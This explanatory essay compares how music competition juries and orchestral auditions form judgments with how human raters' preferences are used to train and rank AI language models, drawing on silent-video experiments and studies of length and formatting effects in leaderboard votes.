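# What studies of expert music judging reveal about superficial cues in human preference feedback

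## How music juries and AI raters turn impressions into scores

In music competitions and orchestral auditions, trained listeners turn their impressions of a performance into marks or votes. Companies that build AI language models rely on similar judgments. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and the companies use these choices, known as preference feedback, to train their models or rank them against each other. In both settings, judges can be swayed by features they weren't asked to assess, such as the way a pianist moves or the length of an answer. Such features are superficial cues, and they may or may not go along with quality.

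Psychologists have studied music judges for decades, and some of their experiments keep the sound constant while changing what the judges see or know. Research on the people who rate AI answers is much newer, so the music findings are a useful source of hypotheses about AI raters. Each hypothesis still needs its own evidence, because the music experiments did not study AI raters.

### How a competition reaches a verdict

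The International Fryderyk Chopin Piano Competition takes place in Warsaw every five years. John Rink, one of the seventeen jurors in 2025, describes that year's competition in *Notes from the Jury*. There were 642 applicants. After two preliminary stages, 84 pianists entered the main competition, 40 went on to the second round, 20 to the third and 11 to the final. The jury heard 155 performances over about three weeks.

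Under the Chopin Competition's *Rules of the Competition Jury* (2025), each juror gives each performance a whole-number mark from 1 to 25. An appendix describes 12 to 15 as "average", 18 to 22 as "very good" and 25 as "perfect". Jurors do not mark their own students. If a mark is more than 3 points from the mean in the first round, or more than 2 points in later rounds, the jury's secretary moves it to that limit and then averages the marks. When the Chopin Competition (2025) published the marks, it gave the example of a pianist whose second-round average is 18.5. If one juror gave that pianist 23, the secretary lowers the mark to 20.5.

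Scores from earlier rounds count towards later ones, and the four rounds make up 10, 20, 35 and 35 percent of the final score. After each of the first three rounds, the jurors see a ranked list of averages without names and decide how many pianists advance. After the final, the list includes names, and a two-thirds majority can move a finalist up or down by one place. Rink recalls that some jurors proposed such changes in 2025, but too few colleagues agreed and the original ranking stood. Eight days later, anyone could look up the scores each juror had given each pianist.

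The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, which rotates among violin, piano, voice and cello, uses a different procedure. According to the competition's *The competition proceedings*, jurors first select musicians from videos and then hear three public rounds, usually with 24 musicians in the semi-final and twelve in the final. They rank only the top six finalists. At the 2025 piano edition, jurors handed their marks to a ministerial official after each round and did not consult one another. Gilles Ledure, the jury's non-voting chair, explains in the interview *Jury Talk* that points lapse after every round because not all jurors can stay for the whole month.

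In Munich, by contrast, the ARD International Music Competition's *Jury Guidelines* (2026) let jurors discuss the average marks and revise the result if they wish. Jurors vote yes or no in the first round for most instruments and give marks from 1 to 9 after that. The guidelines name five qualities to assess, including technical skill and "artistic personality", but give them no weights. The organisers keep the marking forms locked away. The same performances could quite easily produce different winners in Warsaw, Brussels and Munich.

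The World Federation of International Music Competitions' *Recommendations for International Music Competitions* (2022) exclude any "non-musical consideration" from the adjudication but do not list what counts as one.

### How an orchestra hires

An audition fills a job, and it moves much faster. The Kennedy Center Opera House Orchestra Musicians' *The Audition Process* describes four vacancies that drew 500 résumés and close to 200 players. Candidates draw lots for the playing order and perform behind a curtain. Each plays the same short orchestral excerpts for about ten minutes, and five or six candidates play per hour. Nine orchestra members then vote by secret ballot, and a player needs five votes to advance. In the final round, the music director also listens and makes the decision.

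Committee members may form their view well before the ten minutes are up. A principal violist, writing in the Eastman School of Music's *15 seconds*, kept an informal record of early guesses about whether the committee would advance a candidate. Ten to fifteen seconds of playing were usually enough for a guess. This is weak evidence about committees in general, because it is one listener's record and the violist's own vote helped produce the outcome. In a survey of 142 orchestras reported in the League of American Orchestras' *Building Equitable Practices in Auditions and Tenure* (2026), 66 percent had no written criteria for assessing candidates.

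At the Kennedy Center, the winner of an orchestra audition serves a trial of one to two years before the post can become permanent, because an audition cannot show whether a player follows a conductor or blends into a section. Orchestras can therefore check their verdicts against how the player performs on the job, a chance that competition juries don't get.

### From a choice between two answers to a score

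In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different language model, and asks which is better. One rhymes neatly in couplets, and the other is looser. Lambert says, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer," and no test can settle which of these poems is better.

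A developer collects many thousands of such choices. Some rating screens offer five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Others offer eight and no tie, so the rater must favor one answer. Lambert reports that almost everyone then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer the rater chose and which they rejected.

What happens next is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

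1. Raters compare or rank answers by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that reflects those verdicts.
4. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

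A variant called direct preference optimization skips the last two steps and trains the language model on the human choices themselves.

The third step needs a way to get from choices to numbers. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, and the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

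P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which the function turns into a 69 percent chance of A being preferred. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a single score has no meaning without another to compare it to. The difference can also be estimated from people's choices. If 69 of 100 people prefer A, the best estimate is ln(69/31), or about 0.8.

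A reward model learns to assign scores from a large number of recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is −ln of the probability the model had given it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty, so a surprising choice affects the scores more than an expected one.

Public leaderboards can use the same formula with one score per model instead of one per answer. On an arena, users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. The best-known of these leaderboards, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is now called Arena.

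The basic formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. If people pick A half the time for its accuracy and half the time for its tidy bullet points, A's score rises just as much as if they had always picked it for accuracy. Some analysts add terms for style to separate the two effects. Lambert objects more broadly that the classical theory behind a single utility score assumes consistent, stable preferences, whereas the preferences raters express drift as they work and depend on how the screen frames the comparison.

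### Cues, weights and the missing answer key

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a description of judgment that fits both settings, the lens model. A judge cannot observe quality directly. The judge has only cues, each of which goes along with quality to some degree, and combines them into a verdict in which some cues count for more than others. In its simplest form:

judgment = weight 1 × cue 1 + weight 2 × cue 2 + … + error

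A study of nurses, *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, sets out the three correlations that researchers use with this model. Ecological validity is the correlation between a cue and the true state, such as a patient's actual level of risk. Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the nurse's judgment. Achievement is the correlation between the judgment and the true state.

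Researchers can often establish a patient's true state and compute all three. A Chopin recital or a goldfish poem has no true state to compare judgments with. Researchers can still find out which cues the judges use, but they cannot measure in the same way how well those cues indicate quality. Much of the dispute about bias in music judging arises from this limit.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimates cue weights from 29,347 AI answers that 1,396 crowdworkers scored from 1 to 100. It compares only answers to the same prompt and controls for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the largest weight, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with 5.56 extra points. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 extra points and refusal language with a loss of 2.14, while cautious phrasing made almost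 no difference. The same crowdworkers had earlier stated how much they cared about a list of attributes such as factuality and helpfulness, but the list did not include length.

These weights are associations. Participants also found longer answers more factual and informative, and some may well have been, since including a necessary step makes an explanation longer. A rater who rewards that step is judging well, but can give the same ratings as one who rewards length itself and would therefore reward padding too. Experiments that change one cue and hold the rest constant can better distinguish these two kinds of rater.

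Whether a cue counts as superficial depends on the question the judge was supposed to answer. The music psychologist Richard Parncutt (2018), in *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, sympathises with the argument that gesture is part of a performance, though he tends to judge by the sound. If gesture is part of the performance, a juror who responds to it is not making a mistake. Coyne's analysis raises a parallel problem for AI, where developers can treat raters as stand-ins for themselves, as witnesses to some fact, or as representatives of the public with a right to decide. A liking for bullet points is plainly an error if the rater's job is to say which answer is true, but much less obviously one if the job is to say which answer people would prefer.

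Parncutt also borrows the terms "reliable" and "valid" from psychological testing. A competition is reliable if the same musicians, competing again at another time or place, would produce the same winner. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Parncutt believes there is a trade-off between the two. Separate marks for qualities such as technique and phrasing make jurors more consistent, but experts disagree about which qualities to include, so a single overall reaction may be truer to the music. That conclusion rests on a view of what music is for rather than on measurement. The trade-off also doesn't always hold, because purely random error in the marks lowers both reliability and validity.

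High agreement can hide a shared bias. If all seventeen jurors in Warsaw added a point for a commanding stage presence, their marks would agree as closely as before, the average would include the extra point, and the rule for outlying marks would not remove it. A larger jury would average out individual quirks but not a bias that every juror shares. *Solo music performance assessment criteria*, a systematic review, describes assessors whose grades correlated strongly although they had never spelled out their criteria. Their agreement could reflect a shared ear for quality or a shared habit.

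AI developers face the same difficulty when they check their raters. Coyne names two usual methods, which are to check whether raters agree with each other and whether they agree with labels the developers wrote. Agreement among raters measures reliability, but agreement with the developers' labels measures validity only if the developers' opinion is what the ratings are meant to capture. Otherwise it just measures conformity with the developers.

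### How close the two settings are

Disagreement among competent judges is normal in both music juries and AI rating. Rink gave the top mark of 25 to a few pianists whom the jury as a whole eliminated, and he holds that in art there is never a simple "right" or "wrong". The analogy is weakest for AI work that can be checked as right or wrong, such as a mathematical result or a piece of code, because developers can then train on the check instead of on opinion.

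Many of the verdicts also involve options that differ little in the quality being judged. Marks below "average" were unusual in Warsaw because the entry standard was so high, and Parncutt observes that reliability suffers when all the best competitors are excellent. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers that are nearly as hard to rank. But not all AI comparisons are this close. The data that Chen and colleagues used date from late 2023 and cover 21 models, and the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart on the 100-point scale.

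Money and careers depend on the results. *Ettore Pagano wins the 2026 Cello Competition!* (Queen Elisabeth Competition, 2026) reports that the winner received €25,000, a series of concerts and the four-year loan of a cello that bears Pablo Casals's name. According to Lambert, Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

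The judges' working conditions have less in common. A second-round recital in Warsaw can last 50 minutes, while the median answer in Chen and colleagues' data was 57 words, which takes perhaps 15 seconds to read, although newer models often write more. In this respect, auditions resemble preference feedback more than competitions do, because they use short excerpts and a vote to pass or reject. Pay does not separate the two groups, since the federation wants competitions to pay their jurors, and people who vote on an arena are ordinary users. Public standing separates them more clearly. Competitions publish their jurors' names and careers, and Warsaw also publishes their marks, whereas a crowdworker has no public reputation to lose over a careless choice.

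The largest difference between music juries and AI raters is how their judgments are used. A jury's marks decide who wins and have little further effect, even if ambitious young pianists study the winning performances. Developers use a rater's choices to train a reward model, then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers that score highly because of a superficial cue.

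## What silent-video experiments show about appearance in music judging

Competition juries see the musicians as well as hear them. In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay, a researcher at University College London and a trained classical musician, reported that people who watched silent clips of competition finalists picked the winner more often than people who heard the same clips. Some newspapers took her paper, *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance*, to mean that looks matter more than sound even at the highest level. Other researchers have repeated the experiments with mixed results, and they disagree about what to conclude when someone picks the winner from a silent clip.

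### Picking the winner with the sound off

Tsay began with videos of her own performances at youth competitions, according to the Harvard Gazette (2013). For the main experiments she used recordings from ten international competitions, mostly for piano, and took a six-second clip of each of the three top finalists. For each competition, participants tried to name the winner from the sound alone, the video without sound, or both together. An answer was correct if it matched the original jury's decision. With three finalists to choose from, someone guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

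Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026), in *When eyes outvote ears*, set out the results of Tsay's seven experiments. Four of them measured how often people found the winner from each kind of clip:

| Experiment | Participants | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 people with little or no experience of classical music | 25.5% | 52.5% | not tested |
| 3 | 185 people with little or no experience of classical music | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% |
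| 4 | 35 professional musicians | 20.5% | 46.6% | not tested |
| 5 | 103 professional musicians | 25.7% | 47.0% | 29.5% |

The professionals came from conservatories, symphony orchestras and professional music organizations, according to Medical Xpress (2013). In experiment 5, each professional judged only one kind of clip. Those who watched silent video chose the winner 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 25.7 percent for those who only listened. Those who had both video and sound chose the winner 29.5 percent of the time, too close to a third to distinguish from guessing. The novices in experiment 3 did much the same. In Public Radio East's *Judging Music With Visual Cues* (2013), Tsay recalls that the professionals who got silent clips were upset with her and had little confidence in their choices.

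A simple model helps to show how large the advantage was. Suppose that a viewer recognizes the winner in some share k of the competitions and guesses blindly in the rest. Then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 1/3

An accuracy of 47.0 percent gives a k of about 0.21. On this model, the professionals recognized the winner from silent video in roughly one competition out of five, and the rest of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Their accuracy is well above chance, but it leaves most of the jury's decisions unexplained.

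In all four experiments, listeners who heard only the sound picked the winner significantly less often than the 33.3 percent expected from blind guessing. They must have shared some preference in sound that tended to favor the losing finalists in these particular clips.

Tsay then tried to find out what the silent viewers were responding to. In experiment 6 she reduced the videos to moving outlines, and 89 participants still chose the winner 48.8 percent of the time, so facial features and most details of dress can't have been necessary. In experiment 7, instead of naming a winner, 262 participants named the finalist who seemed most passionate, most creative, most confident and so on. The finalist silent viewers found most passionate was the jury's winner 59.6 percent of the time, but the one they found most confident was the winner only 37.4 percent of the time. When people made the same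 choices from sound, they picked the winner between 26.1 and 39.5 percent of the time. Tsay told WGBH's *How To Win That Music Competition* (2013) that she wouldn't necessarily call such judgments superficial, because passion and involvement are part of a high-quality performance.

Few people expected the silent clips to be useful. In experiment 1, Tsay offered a bonus for correct guesses and let participants choose which type of recording they wanted, though choosing video with sound reduced the bonus. Of the participants, 58.5 percent chose sound alone, 27.4 percent chose video with sound, and about 14 percent chose silent video, which would have earned them the most. People who rate AI answers also make choices that differ from their stated priorities.

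A second paper by Tsay, published in 2014, extended the finding to ensembles. Novices who watched six-second silent clips from eight ensemble competitions identified the winning group 46.4 percent of the time, and professional musicians did so 40.1 percent of the time. Chance was again one in three. In one experiment, Tsay showed only one player from each group. Viewers did better than chance when that player was the leader, such as the first violinist of a string quartet (43.2 percent), but not when it was another member (33.4 percent).

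### Replications with old and new clips

Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) ran the first independent test, reported in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*. They began with a direct replication, using nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and 375 participants. People who watched silent video picked the winner 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 29.7 percent for those who heard only the sound and 36.4 percent for those who had both. This matched Tsay's pattern, although the silent viewers beat chance by less than half as much as Tsay's novices had.

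In their second experiment, Mehr and colleagues used new six-second clips and asked 300 people to choose between a winner and a runner-up, so guessing would give 50 percent. Silent viewers scored 51.1 percent, listeners 44.6 percent and people with both 42.6 percent. Mehr and colleagues count this as a failed replication because the silent viewers did no better than chance. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, reanalyzed the data and object that the silent viewers still did significantly better than the listeners, which was the comparison Tsay cared about.

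Both descriptions fit the numbers, but they concern different questions. Silent video beat sound in this experiment only because the sound steered people towards the runner-up. The video did not detectably help them pick the winner.

The change from three options to two also matters. Mehr and colleagues point out that a viewer who can always rule out the weakest of three finalists, and then guesses between the other two, will score 50 percent. Most of Tsay's silent-video scores are slightly below that. Her viewers may have been good at spotting who came third but poor at telling first from second, in which case they would do poorly when choosing between only the winner and the runner-up.

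The third experiment widened the gap in quality by pairing each of five winners with a competitor eliminated in an earlier round. The clips were still six seconds long, and 150 people took part. Participants who only heard the clips now picked the winner 68.4 percent of the time, and those who had both sound and picture did so 63.6 percent of the time. Those who watched silent video were right 45.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

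In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, Wilbiks and Yi (2022) showed the silent versions of Tsay's ensemble clips to 96 people with little or no musical training, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. The participants were right 35.0 percent of the time. Wilbiks and Yi calculated that this result is about 4.7 times as probable if people were guessing as it is if they could pick out winners. Their abstract extends the conclusion to sound and to video with sound, but they tested only silent video. The experiment therefore failed to replicate one part of Tsay's result and did not compare sight with sound.

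Chiba and colleagues tested whether the size of the quality gap explained the disagreement. Reviewers approved their predictions and planned analysis before the researchers collected the data. The 155 Japanese participants judged pairs of pianists and pairs of players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a three-stringed folk instrument. Each instrument had five close pairs (first against second place) and five wide pairs (first against a lower place).

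With the pianists, silent video led to clearly more correct choices than sound in the close pairs, with no meaningful difference in the wide ones. With the shamisen players, there was no meaningful difference in the close pairs, and sound led to more correct choices in the wide ones. A wider gap moved the advantage towards sound for both instruments, but the point at which one sense overtook the other differed.

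The materials may account for some of this. Three of the five lower-placed pianists had come third or reached the semi-final, so the "wide" gap was not very wide. The shamisen videos also gave viewers less to see, because the players wore more casual clothes, sometimes jeans, and moved less than the pianists, and the camera stayed still.

A test with tighter control over the music came from Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025), who examined whether the advantage of silent video depends on the judge's own musical background. They used high-school brass bands, which must choose from a short list of set pieces at Japanese competitions. Each set of clips contained three bands playing the same passage, filmed from angles as similar as the researchers could find. All the bands had won gold awards, but only one in each set had gone on to the national competition. The 301 participants tried to pick the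 best performance:

| Participants | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 brass band musicians | 39.4% | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| 78 other musicians | 29.4% | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| 52 non-musicians | 35.7% | 43.2% | 37.9% |

The other musicians did far better with silent video than with sound, even though the bands were playing the same notes. The brass band musicians showed no such advantage, and sound was the only format in which they did better than guessing. The non-musicians' scores leaned the same way as the other musicians' scores, but only 18 non-musicians saw the silent clips, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

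Vogt and colleagues applied similar controls to soloists. They searched international violin competitions for semi-finals in which the eventual winner and two rivals had played the same piece, then took clips of the same passage from each performance, filmed from a similar camera position. Only four competitions met the requirements. In one set, three violinists play the same bars of a Mozart concerto in close-up. The clips follow whole musical phrases and last 16 to 25 seconds instead of six.

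The 104 participants identified the winner 50.5 percent of the time from silent video, 35.1 percent from sound and 38.0 percent from both. Only the silent-video score was better than chance, and it was significantly higher than the other two. Mehr and colleagues had predicted that the effect would disappear once researchers matched clips for features such as camera angle. It persisted with these violinists, so differences in repertoire and filming are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But four competitions are a small sample, and the matching was imperfect, since at least one violinist in the Menuhin Competition set played in a different room.

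### From a viewer's guess to a juror's reasons

Tsay concluded in her paper that people "depend primarily on visual information" when they judge music, and she told WGBH that the original judges had "heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound." But no experiment in this line of research observed a jury at work. Participants guessed what a jury had decided, and the researchers scored the guesses.

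An analysis in The Conversation points out that matching a jury is different from judging quality. The writer still thinks looks swayed the jurors, and reasonably so, since the best three pianists in a strong field may differ very little in how they play. That could explain why silent viewers agreed with the juries, but the viewers could also have seen signs of something the jurors heard. Wilbiks and Yi give the example of a long, flowing bow stroke, which may show viewers that the playing is fluid when listeners could hear it just as well. In that case, silent viewers could pick out the winners even if the jurors had listened with their eyes shut.

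In terms of Brunswik's lens model, Tsay's experiments show that visible movement correlates with the jury's verdict, but they don't measure how much weight the jurors gave to movement.

Brief clips may also favor sight over sound. A few seconds can be enough to see that a pianist is absorbed and at ease, but they include hardly any of the phrasing and structure that a juror hears over a whole recital. Tsay tested clips from 1 to 60 seconds long, and *Eye of the Beholder* (Waddell and Williamon, 2017) reports that her main results held at every length. But even a minute is short compared with a Warsaw recital, which can last 50 minutes. In the violin experiment, the "correct" answer depended partly on a final round that the participants neither saw nor heard.

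The results for video with sound are the hardest to reconcile with Tsay's conclusion. Participants who got both picture and sound were in the position most like that of jurors. Among Tsay's professionals, 29.5 percent of the choices were correct with picture and sound, against 47.0 percent with the picture alone, and Vogt and colleagues' participants showed a similar but smaller drop. Hearing the music changed what people chose, which it should not have done to this extent if they relied mainly on what they saw whenever they could see it. Six seconds of sound may distract people in a way that a full performance would not, but that is a guess about juries that the clips can't confirm.

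These findings also rest on few performances. Tsay repeatedly used the same ten sets of clips. Mehr and colleagues reused nine of them for their successful replication, and Chiba and colleagues took their close piano pairs from the same source. Testing more people on the same clips shows how reliably people respond to those clips, but it adds little information about other competitions.

Suppose that all viewers chose the same finalist in every set. The average score would then depend on ten outcomes, no matter how many people took part. If the viewers' shared taste were unrelated to the jury's, they would still get five or more of the ten right about 21 percent of the time. Real viewers disagree, and Mehr and colleagues found the pattern consistent across the sets, so luck is a less likely explanation than this calculation suggests. Even so, new clips strengthen the evidence more than new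 participants do, which is why the brass band and violin experiments matter despite their modest size.

Some of the original clips also differ in ways that have little to do with the musician. Mehr and colleagues noticed that some show the performer's hands in detail and others hide them. Some performers wear revealing outfits while their rivals dress conservatively, and the camera moves in only some clips. Tsay's outline videos hide most of the clothing, but presumably not the camera movement.

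### The same sound with a different picture

A better way to test whether appearance changes a judgment is to keep the sound identical and swap the picture. Klaus-Ernst Behne did this in a German experiment published in 1990, which he and Wöllner describe and repeat in *Seeing or hearing the pianists* (2011). A pianist recorded pieces by Brahms and Chopin on video. Other pianists then pretended to play along to the first pianist's soundtrack, and 93 musicians and non-musicians rated the videos. Samma and colleagues report that the ratings differed depending on who appeared to be playing. According to Waddell and Williamon, even highly trained musicians took the doctored videos for real performances.

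This is more direct evidence than a guess about a winner, because it doesn't depend on the jurors' hidden reasons or on any real difference in how the pianists sound. If ratings of the same recording differ systematically with the picture, the picture must have caused the difference.

Waddell and Williamon used the same approach to follow judgments over time. A student at the Royal College of Music in London played a three-minute Chopin étude in a concert hall, and the researchers edited the footage into five versions. In the standard version, the pianist walks on confidently, looks at the audience and bows deeply. In another, he comes on with his hands in his pockets, makes little eye contact and gives a short bow before the same performance. Each of 105 participants watched one version and moved a slider to rate the playing from 1 to 70.

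People who saw the poor entrance gave their first rating about 8 seconds into the music on average, compared with about 19 seconds for everyone else. Musicians who saw it also gave lower first ratings, averaging 34.9 points against 47.3 for non-musicians. But after 25 seconds of music the musicians' ratings had recovered, and the final marks did not differ significantly from those for the standard version.

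The other three versions included a serious mistake two-thirds of the way through, where the pianist stops and has to find his place, a frustrated facial expression, or both. When viewers heard the mistake and saw the pianist's frustration, they lowered their marks by 19 points on average. Much of that drop lasted, with a final rating of 36.0 compared with 46.8 for the standard version. When they heard the mistake but saw no reaction, musicians took off 12 points and non-musicians about 2, and the final marks were not significantly lower than for the standard version. A frustrated face without a mistake made no difference to the marks.

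The pianist's visible reaction made a real fault count for longer, but it did not create a fault where there was none. A screen at an orchestral audition would hide the grimace but not the wrong notes. The experiment involved one pianist and one piece, with only about 21 people watching each version, and it gives little indication of how big the effect would be in a jury that compares dozens of pianists.

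Wilbiks and Yi describe another experiment, in which Griffiths and Reay combined the sound of professional and amateur performances with the picture of one or the other. Viewers rated amateur sound with a professional picture above professional sound with an amateur picture on all three scales, even though the gap in sound was presumably wide. Musical training made no significant difference.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Platz and Kopiez combined 15 comparisons, with 1,298 participants in total, between ratings of performances people could see and hear and ratings of performances they could only hear. Vogt and colleagues, who include Kopiez, give the average effect as d = 0.51, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.59. This means that seeing the performer raised ratings by about half a standard deviation (the usual spread between ratings) on average. If ratings follow a bell curve,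 a random rating from the group that could see the performer would be higher than one from the group that could only listen about 64 percent of the time.

Appearance affects a ranking only when some competitors gain more from it than others. If video raised every competitor's marks by the same half of a standard deviation, the order would stay the same, so this average does not show that appearance changes who wins. Behne's doubles and the frustrated pianist are evidence that some performers do gain more than others, and the meta-analysis found that video's influence on ratings is neither rare nor tiny.

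The findings on physical attractiveness and dress are much less consistent. Waddell and Williamon cite an experiment by Wapnick and colleagues in which attractiveness raised the ratings of women but not men, and only in 25-second excerpts. Dress affected the ratings of men at 25 and 115 seconds but not at 55. It is hard to explain why the effect would disappear only at the middle length, so chance may have played a part. More movement does not always earn a better mark either. Vogt and colleagues describe an experiment in which it did for one of two excerpts, while in the other the particular gestures seemed to matter more than their size.

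### Close calls and expertise

Appearance can decide a close contest even if jurors give it little weight. Suppose a juror's verdict is 80 percent sound and 20 percent appearance. The difference between two pianists' marks is then:

difference in marks = 0.8 × difference in sound + 0.2 × difference in appearance

In this example, a juror gives sound a weight of 0.8 and appearance a weight of 0.2. If Anna sounds 2 points better and Ben looks 3 points better, Anna wins by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 point. If Anna sounds only half a point better, Ben wins by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, even though the weights are the same. Visible differences can therefore predict the winner among excellent finalists, who sound similar, even if the jurors don't rely "primarily" on what they see. Chiba and colleagues suggest that people also turn more to visual information as the difference in quality shrinks, which would mean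 that the weights change. The experiments don't distinguish between these accounts because participants recorded only their choices.

The evidence for a close-call effect is fairly good but untidy. The third experiment by Mehr and colleagues supports it, as does the shift towards sound that Chiba and colleagues found with both instruments. Tsay's own supplementary experiments also fit, since they used clips from youth competitions, where standards vary more, and participants did about equally well with silent video and with sound (70 against 69 percent in one experiment and 56 against 53 percent in another).

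However, Chiba and colleagues used the same wide piano pairs on which listeners had scored 68.4 percent, and their Japanese participants did no better with sound than with silent video. For her 2014 paper, Tsay paired clips of the world's ten top-ranked orchestras with clips of regional or university orchestras, a difference that ought to be audible. Listeners scored 53.0 percent, barely better than chance, while people who watched silent video scored 64.3 percent. Famous orchestras may be easier to recognize by sight than unknown pianists, for instance from the hall or the conductor, so this comparison may not be a pure test of how people judge playing. It does show that even when the gap in quality is wide, people don't always judge better from sound than from silent video, at least with six-second clips.

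Whether expertise protects a judge depends on the kind of expertise. Tsay's professionals were no better than novices at identifying winners by ear. Mehr and colleagues found that general musical skill made no visible difference either. They tested whether participants could tell if two short melodies or rhythms were the same, and high scorers relied on the silent clips as much as everyone else.

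Specialist knowledge may help more. Samma and colleagues note that Tsay had asked orchestral musicians to judge pianists, and in their own data only people who had played in brass bands beat chance when listening to brass bands. Vogt and colleagues found that professional violinists and violists were better than non-players at picking the winning violinist from sound alone. Both results are fragile, because the violin experiment included only six professional string players and the brass band musicians were right 39.4 percent of the time, only six points above chance. The brass band musicians were also experienced players rather than adjudicators, with an average of eight years in a band. A competition jury usually has far more specialist experience than either group, so it could be less open to visual influence, but none of these experiments tested one.

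Training can also make a judge more sensitive to appearance. In Waddell and Williamon's experiment, the musicians marked the pianist down for walking on stage with his hands in his pockets, but the non-musicians did not. The musicians had presumably learned from years of concert-going how a serious performer is supposed to enter.

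## Length, formatting and waiting time in ratings of AI answers

People who compare AI answers usually see only text, but that text can vary in length, in its use of headings and bullet points, and in how quickly it loads. Public leaderboards have collected millions of votes, so researchers can estimate how strongly each of these features correlates with winning. Like the silent-video results, these estimates don't show whether a feature swayed the judges or just accompanied something they were right to reward.

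### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula

In August 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini tied for sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which surprised people who had found Claude better. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, tested whether writing style could explain such results. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which LMSYS called style control.

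Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each difference in style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. A regression finds the scores and weights that make the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS included four features: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It measured length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

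The regression can separate a model's score from its style because the same two models answer many questions. If model A beats model B more often on questions where A writes more than usual, the regression attributes part of A's success to length. If A always wrote exactly twice as much as B, the votes between them could not show whether people liked A's content or its length.

A gap of 20 tokens is large between two short answers and trivial between two long ones, so LMSYS divided the difference in length by the total:

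z for length = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, this gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS then put all the features on a common scale to make their weights comparable. Length had by far the largest weight:

| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with length only | Weight with formatting only |
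|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | not included |
| Lists | 0.031 | not included | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | not included | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | not included | 0.056 |

Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its votes against a rival and its answers are always about one unit longer on the common scale. That win rate corresponds to a difference of 0.41 in the formula. Length accounts for 0.25 of that, which leaves 0.16 for the model itself. The model would therefore win 54 percent of votes if both wrote equally long answers.

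The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the analysis. Answers with lists also tend to be longer, so an analysis that leaves out length attributes its effect to lists. The weight for length may be inflated in the same way by features that LMSYS did not measure. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can also make it better. In that case, style control would penalize a model for being thorough. LMSYS described the analysis as observational and hoped to follow it with randomized trials of length and formatting.

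Correcting for style reordered the 2024 leaderboard considerably. GPT-4o-mini dropped from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. These changes show how much a ranking can depend on whether the formula accounts for style.

### What Arena corrects for now

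Style control has since become standard on Arena's main text leaderboard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, labels the ranking of October 28, 2026 "style control, default view". However, Arena removed style control from its leaderboard for web-search answers in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

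Arena has also added terms for cues unrelated to formatting. Since March 2026 it has turned some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, with two randomly chosen models each writing the next answer. Models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers, and in May Arena added a term to remove that advantage. Users may have preferred an answer that continued in a familiar manner.

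Tone has had less influence on the official ranking. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, using a language model to sort answers into five groups from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, before accounting for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. In the full regression, the weight was only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

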